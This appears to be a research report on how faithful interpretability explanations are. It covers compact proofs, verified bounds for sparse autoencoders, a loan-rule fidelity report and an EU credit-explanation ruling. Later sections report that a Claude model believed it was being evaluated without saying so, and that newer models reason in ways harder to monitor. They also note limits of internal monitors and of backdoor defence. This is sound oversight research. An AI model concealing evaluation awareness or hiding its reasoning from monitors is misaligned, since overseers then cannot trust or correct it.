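The brute-force proof runs the model on all of the nearly 17 million sequences and uses no understanding of how it works. The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations, and that number grows with the cube of how many numbers there are to choose from. It relies on attention taking a weighted average, which means that a mixture of wrong numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would. The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that larger numbers get more attention. It groups all numbers well below the largest and uses a worst-case estimate for the group. It takes 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but it doesn't guarantee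 the right answer on about 30% of sequences, even though the model gets nearly all of those right.

The proof uses worst-case reasoning, but it guarantees only average accuracy, not that the explanation matches the model on every sequence. Faithfulness affects the guarantee indirectly, because a less accurate explanation leaves more of the model's behavior to be covered by worst-case assumptions. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. In the clearest case, this accounted for about 41% of the variation between models.

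*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a model's mechanism. This works only if the proof makes good use of the explanation. One version of the sub-cubic proof assumed the worst value for the same number separately in each part of the calculation, even if those values differed, and guaranteed an accuracy of 0.349. Handling averages separately from variations around them raised this to 0.702. The models and the explanation were the same, so a weak guarantee may result from the proof rather than the explanation.

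### How small errors become useless bounds

If a calculation contains 100 unrelated errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum will usually be around 10 in size. Without information about how the errors are related, a proof has to allow for a sum of 100. Multiplication makes the gap much larger.

Gross and colleagues give an example from one of their models. After they accounted for the main pattern in its attention, what remained was the product of four matrices (grids of numbers) that looked like noise. This remainder could change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, each step up from one number to the next adds about 7 to the score, so the remainder is harmless. Proving this cheaply is difficult:

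| How the proof limits the remainder | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and inspect every entry | 1.85 |
| Multiply the matrices and calculate the most the result can stretch any input | 10.7 |
| Calculate the most each matrix can stretch any input and multiply the four figures | 43 |
| Use a cheaper measure of each matrix's size and multiply the four figures | 2,732 |

The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so with a limit of 2,732, the proof can't rule out that the model attends more to 0 than to 63. A better method that also takes little compute lowered the limit to 97, but the proof still can't establish which of two numbers gets more attention if they are less than about 14 apart. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors like these don't build up in a network. If they are right, a short explanation could be faithful in practice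 and still not support a short proof.

Later work has tried to avoid writing each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe many layers. The proof limits the error at each layer in terms of the error at the layer before:

error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + new error at layer l

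K is the most a layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the upper bound on the error after ten layers is about 102. The resulting bounds were informative for a single MLP layer, but too loose to show anything about a whole 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

Much of the error in the MLP layers arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's input in one feature. This raised the largest feature's average share of the input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoders reconstructed the model's activity almost as accurately as before. The change should make proofs easier, but it has not yet produced a useful bound for a whole model.

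### Certificates for single layers of language models

By September 2026, verifiers could handle individual layers of language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Ladner and Althoff (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) proved limits on how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders can stray from the layers they describe. They took a sentence, replaced words with synonyms or had a language model rephrase it, and recorded the activity at a chosen word for each version. The guarantee covers the smallest box containing all the recorded values. As with Hadad and colleagues' circuits, the verifier examines the layer and its replacement together and bounds the difference between them.

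A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on the worst error, and the verifier gives an upper bound. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median bounds were 0.055 and 0.225 when the versions of a sentence differed by one synonym. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the medians were 0.187 and 1.935. The wider region raised the upper bound much more than the lower one.

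In all the models, the worst error grew in later layers. In GPT-2, both the lower and upper limits rose, so the growth there wasn't only due to a weakness of the verifier. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 with the verifier's limits in mind reduced the provable error by about 90%, but the result was still poor. The median limit was about 50, for regions in which a typical sentence's values could move by no more than about 0.7.

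The retrained autoencoder had fewer active features on average (13.9 compared with 74.4), but only two or three of the top 20 provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the region. GPT-2 may be part of the reason, because it changed its predicted next word for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful description of its activity should change when the activity does.

One of Ladner and Althoff's examples uses a request to "culture a sample using laboratory equipment". Four of the eight strongest features for "culture" related to biology. A search of the box around the sentence and its one-synonym variants, such as "somebody" for "someone", found a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight. But that point is an internal state, and the example doesn't include a sentence that produces it. The box contains many combinations of values that paraphrases may never produce, so a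 guarantee over the whole box can be stricter than a user needs. It can also miss unrecorded paraphrases that fall outside the box.

No one has yet combined these results into a certificate for a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff propose checking that every possible output of one layer fits inside the box certified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were still about five times too small for this.

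### Guarantees with a stated probability

Statistical guarantees take much less computation because they allow a small chance of error. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) uses a statistical guarantee for the stability of explanations, since nobody can calculate exactly how sharply a large network can respond to a change in its input. The method takes similar inputs and measures how much their explanations differ relative to the difference between the inputs. It then sets a limit by adding a margin to the high end of these ratios, so that the limit holds with a chosen confidence. According to the paper, a guarantee about a model's predictions can still hold when the explanations are no longer faithful.

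*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) derives guarantees for labels such as "this neuron responds to dogs". Labeling a neuron means searching for a concept that matches known outputs, much as machine learning searches for a model whose outputs match known concepts. Because the problems are so similar, theory developed for machine learning can help show when a label that fits the examples can be trusted beyond them.

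Stability is easier to guarantee than faithfulness, but easy to mistake for it. *Certified Circuits* repeats the search for a circuit on versions of the dataset with random examples deleted, and makes no decision on components whose inclusion is too uncertain. This guarantees that the circuit won't change if someone edits a limited number of examples. But a method that returned the same circuit for every model would also be perfectly stable, even if the circuit were unfaithful. Ladner and Althoff make the same point about a replacement network whose active features never change.

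Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what unexplained errors typically do. For the 100 errors of +1 or −1, this would give a figure near 10 instead of 100. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* reported progress on a related problem. Its method calculates a network's average output without running the network on samples, and matches the accuracy of sampling with less computation. So far it applies only to wide, untrained networks with random weights. Typical-case estimates would also be a poor defence against a backdoor, because whoever planted it would have designed the network to misbehave in unusual cases.

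### Whether certificates rescue the strict view

A certificate addresses Rudin's worry that users can't tell which explanations are wrong, because no input within its region has an error above the tolerance. The user still has to know that an input lies in the region. For an image, the user can easily check this by comparing its pixels with those of the certified examples. For a box of internal states, the user can run the model and see whether its activity falls inside the box.

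This is less than the strict view requires, because a circuit certified with a tolerance of 2.0 can be slightly wrong on every image. A strict critic could insist on a tolerance of zero, but the search would then have to keep every component that changes the output even slightly anywhere in the region.

The certificates for circuits also compare outputs, while the strict view requires an explanation to match the model's reasons. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, two features are always equal, so a verifier restricted to those inputs would certify the surrogate that uses the wrong one. Checking a wider region where the features vary separately would expose the mistake, so the choice of region affects whether a certificate is evidence about the model's reasons.

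A verifier also doesn't always produce a result. When Hadad and colleagues checked the CIFAR-10 circuits for patching robustness, 31% of the checks timed out, and the published percentages exclude them. A critic who counts an explanation as unfaithful until it is proven faithful would reject the circuits whose checks timed out, even though the verifier found nothing wrong with them.

Where a short list of rules is adequate, Rudin's remedy provides certainty with far less computation. A lender can check four combinations of income and debt to prove that "approve if income is high and debt is low" is exactly right for every applicant without a guarantor. The CIFAR-10 certificates, which covered regions around three photographs for a network with 72 filters, took at least 50 minutes each.

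## How to report partial faithfulness

Most explanations don't come with a certificate, so the people who publish them have to tell readers where the explanations are wrong. An average score isn't enough for that. The table shows several proposed additions to the score, each applied to the surrogate "approve if income is high".

| What to report | For the loan surrogate | What a reader still doesn't know |
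|---|---|---|
| Average fidelity | 92% | Who the other 8% are |
| Fidelity at each size | 92% with one condition, 96% with two, 100% with three | Who gets a wrong prediction from the shortest rule |
| Fidelity for the worst group | 0% with a guarantor | Whether it does as badly for a group nobody checked |
| A region where it holds | Always right if debt is low and there is no guarantor | How often it is right elsewhere |
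| A confidence for each prediction | 82% for someone with low income and low debt | Whether this person is one of the other 18% |
| The unexplained remainder | 40 wrong approvals and 40 wrong refusals | Why the model differs from the rule there |

Reporting fidelity at each explanation size is most useful to someone who can still choose between explanations. A lender who saw that a third condition removes every error would probably drop the short rule. Percentiles help when errors vary in magnitude, as KL divergences do. They add nothing here because each of the surrogate's errors is 0 or 1, so the average determines every percentile.

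### Precision and coverage

Anchors, the method that looks for features sufficient to preserve a decision, gives each explanation a stated region. Its explanations are rules such as "if income is high and debt is low, the model approves". Two numbers describe a rule A that explains the output on input x:

precision = Pr( f(z) = f(x) given that z meets A's conditions )

coverage = Pr( z meets A's conditions )

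Precision is another name for the same-decision probability. The user sets a minimum precision, and the method looks for the rule with the highest coverage that reaches it. Dembinsky and colleagues list coverage and fidelity as separate criteria for explanations. For the lender's 1,000 applicants, some possible rules are:

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| High income: approves | 60% | 93.3% |
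| High income and low debt: approves | 56% | 100% |
| Has a guarantor: approves | 4% | 100% |
| Low income and no guarantor: refuses | 36% | 100% |
| High debt: refuses | 22% | 100% |

Adding the condition "low debt" to the first rule lowers its coverage by four percentage points and removes all its errors. The other four rules make no errors on these applicants and together cover all 1,000. They are still not a complete account of the model, though a reader could easily take them for one, because an applicant with high debt and a guarantor would meet the conditions of two rules that contradict each other. No applicant has had that combination yet. A report should therefore describe the population next to any precision figure.

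A reported precision also needs the number of cases it is based on. Suppose the lender treats its applicants as a random sample of future ones. If a rule was right in all 560 cases, its precision is at least 99.5%, with 95% confidence. If it was right in all 40 cases, the lower bound is only 92.8% at the same confidence level.

### Showing the remainder

Anthropic's attribution graphs use error nodes to show which parts of the model's activity they leave unexplained. A newer method from the company gives its explanations in ordinary sentences, which makes the unexplained part harder to see. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity into a written description,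 and the other uses only that description to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

The difference between the real activity and the rebuilt version gives a number for every explanation. A large difference means that the description left a lot out. But a description can contain false sentences even when the difference is small, because the two copies of the model learn together and could come to use a false phrase as a code for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested.

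They also used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They confirmed the findings in their case studies with independent methods. Anyone who publishes such a description should also check it with independent methods and report the result, since the rebuilding error can't show which sentence is wrong.

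### A confidence for each explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg suggested putting a confidence on the explanation of a single decision. This requires first choosing a claim that can turn out true or false, such as that the surrogate's prediction will match the model's decision.

Suppose a broker uses "approve if income is high" to advise people before they apply. The broker knows each client's income and debt but hasn't asked about a guarantor. The lender's records show how often the surrogate was right about similar people:

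| Income and debt | Applicants | Surrogate was right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | 560 | 560 | 100% |
| High income, high debt | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Low income, low debt | 220 | 180 | 82% |
| Low income, high debt | 180 | 180 | 100% |

These figures are calibrated, which means that predictions with a stated confidence of 82% are right 82% of the time. But giving every client a confidence of 92% would also be calibrated, since the surrogate is right for 920 of the 1,000 clients. To be useful, the confidence also has to be higher for predictions that are more likely to be right.

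The Brier score tests both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Stating 92% confidence for every prediction scores 0.074, and the figures in the table score 0.033.

The table still misleads people with a guarantor. All 40 of them are among the 220 people with low income and low debt, so the broker tells each of them that the surrogate's prediction is 82% reliable, when it is wrong for all 40. The broker could fix this by also asking people whether they have a guarantor, because the surrogate is always right about the other 180.

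The confidence also depends on who applies. In the earlier example, a fifth of applications after the advertising campaign come from new applicants with a guarantor, low income and low debt. The surrogate would then be right for only 38% of all applicants with low income and low debt, so a broker who kept quoting 82% would be badly overconfident.

Some confidence figures measure only how much an explanation changes between runs. LIME's scores change a little because it varies the input at random, and using more variations makes the scores steadier. But a steady explanation can still be wrong, like the narrow-neighborhood rule that left out guarantors.

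Encouragingly, the classifier that Li and colleagues used to choose prompts for Gemma 2 2B shows that a language model's internal activity can help predict where an explanation will hold, at least for one task in a small model. It doesn't show that a stated confidence would be calibrated on other tasks.

### Withholding an explanation

A broker could make a prediction only when the confidence reaches a set minimum. With a minimum of 90%, the broker would advise 740 of the 1,000 applicants and always be right. The other 260 would get no prediction, although the surrogate is correct for 180 of them. With a minimum of 80%, the broker would advise 960 applicants and be wrong for 40, all of whom have a guarantor.

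A report on such a policy needs to give both the share of people who get an explanation and how accurate the explanation is for them. Otherwise anyone could reach 100% accuracy by explaining only the easiest cases. Both figures should also be available for separate groups. With a minimum of 90%, for example, the broker withholds the prediction from everyone with a guarantor but from only 23% of everyone else. Subhash and colleagues use "homogeneity" for whether a property such as fidelity is the same across inputs, especially across groups of people.

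After the decision, the lender can compare the surrogate's output with the model's and withhold the explanation when they differ, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely they are to match. That leaves 920 explanations, including the 180 that give low income as the only reason even though a higher income wouldn't have changed the decision. The lender can find these cases by raising the income in each application and running the model again.

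### How people respond to explanations and warnings

A stated confidence or warning only helps if people take notice of it. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people trusted predictions more readily when given an explanation, often without examining it carefully. Balagopalan and colleagues cite one study in which explanations made people more likely to trust a bad model even when it was clearly wrong, and another in which the explanations people found most useful were also ones they trusted when they shouldn't have. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that experts are also prone to trust explanations too much.

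In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, 88% of participants who saw the most misleading surrogate were willing to deploy the model, despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Every participant got the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced trust. But it does show that, even after a general warning, most people can still trust a model they would reject if they saw its rules.

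A warning about one explanation might work better, because it gives people a reason to treat that explanation differently from the others. The evidence above doesn't settle this. Balagopalan and colleagues found that larger fidelity gaps may lead to less equal accuracy between groups, but they simulated the decisions made with the help of explanations, so their results can't show whether real people would read a warning and act on it.

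Balagopalan and colleagues think "cognitive forcing" is promising. This means designing the task so that people have to engage with the explanation before they use it. A simpler precaution is to state within the explanation which cases it covers. People can skip a footnote about guarantors, but the limit is harder to miss if the explanation reads "for applicants without a guarantor and with low debt, the model approves if income is high."

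### A model report for the loan surrogate

A full report on the surrogate could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | "Approve if income is high" |
| Type of claim | A summary of the loan model's decisions, not a description of how it reaches them |
| Complexity | One condition; the model uses three facts |
| Population | All 1,000 of the lender's applicants: 60% have a high income, 22% have high debt and 4% have a guarantor. Nobody with a guarantor has a high income or high debt |
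| Method of test | The lender ran the rule and the model on every applicant and counted matching decisions |
| Average fidelity | 92% (920 of 1,000) |
| Worst groups | 0% for applicants with a guarantor (0 of 40) and 0% for those with high income and high debt (0 of 40) |
| Direction of errors | Predicts refusal for the 40 with a guarantor, whom the model approves; predicts approval for the 40 with high income and high debt, whom the model refuses |
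| Where it is always right | Applicants with low debt and no guarantor |
| Test of the reason | Changing income alone changes the model's decision for 740 of 1,000 applicants; the rule predicts a change for all of them |
| Longer alternatives | 96% with two conditions, 100% with three |
| Unsuitable uses | Refusal notices, advice to people with a guarantor, and populations where guarantors are more common |

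Calling the rule a summary of predictions follows Rudin's proposal for such rules. The reason is tested because comparing decisions can't show that income made no difference to some applicants. To use the 92% as an estimate for future applicants from the same population, the lender should add a range of about 90% to 94% for sampling error.

A report on a circuit would need more detail about the test, including the replacement values, the measure of success and whether the researchers averaged before or after dividing.

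The entry on longer alternatives may be the most valuable one here, because after reading it most readers would ask for the rule with three conditions, which is short enough for anyone to use. No such rule exists for a large language model, so readers would have to rely on the entries about errors and unsuitable uses.

### What EU law asks of an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22 on how much a company has to explain about an automated credit decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, the customer's credit score was in fact good.

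The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide this, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice. According to the CJEU's unofficial press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used, and how.

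Handing over the algorithm doesn't meet the legal test, because an algorithm alone is not sufficiently concise and intelligible. So the most complete explanation possible can fail the test. The Court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

For the loan model, an explanation of this kind can be short and entirely true. The lender could tell an applicant with low income, high debt and no guarantor: "You would have been approved with a guarantor, or with both a high income and low debt. A higher income alone would not have been enough." The lender can check this by running the model on the altered applications. "Your income was too low" is shorter, but it probably wouldn't meet the Court's standard, since the applicant couldn't tell from it that the model also used debt and the lack of a guarantor.

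The words "actually applied" also count against the extra conditions that Zhong and colleagues add to protect a lender's model from copying. An explanation that includes an age limit that played no part in the refusal gives the applicant a poor account of which data the model used and how.

Under the ruling, a company that wants to protect a trade secret must instead give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the applicant can see. The CJEU also held that national law can't exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

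The ruling makes it risky for a lender to withhold an explanation just because its surrogate seems unreliable. The applicant has a right to information about the decision, whatever method the lender uses to explain it. If the surrogate fails, the lender has to find a better explanation. The Austrian court had faulted Dun & Bradstreet for not even giving sufficient reasons why it couldn't provide the information.

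The ruling sets no maximum length or error for an explanation, although Rao recommends that regulators set both. The ruling requires a true account of what mattered to the decision but not a complete description of the model, as does the US rule on credit refusals. A lender can't show compliance by reporting 92% fidelity, because the person asking may be among the 8% of cases where the explanation doesn't match the model.

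### Anthropic's statement about its own tools

AI companies can also state the limits of the tools they use to examine their own models. Anthropic's interpretability team did so on December 3, 2026, when Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's methods for monitoring a model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

The team is working on these methods because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's statement is a warning against responding to these changes by using internal monitoring as a replacement for reading what the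 model writes.

It is a limit on use, like the last entry in the loan report. An engineer who reads it knows to keep other safeguards in place. To decide how much a monitor adds as a second check, the engineer would also need to know the share of known problems it catches, its false alarm rate, and which models and kinds of behavior the tests covered.
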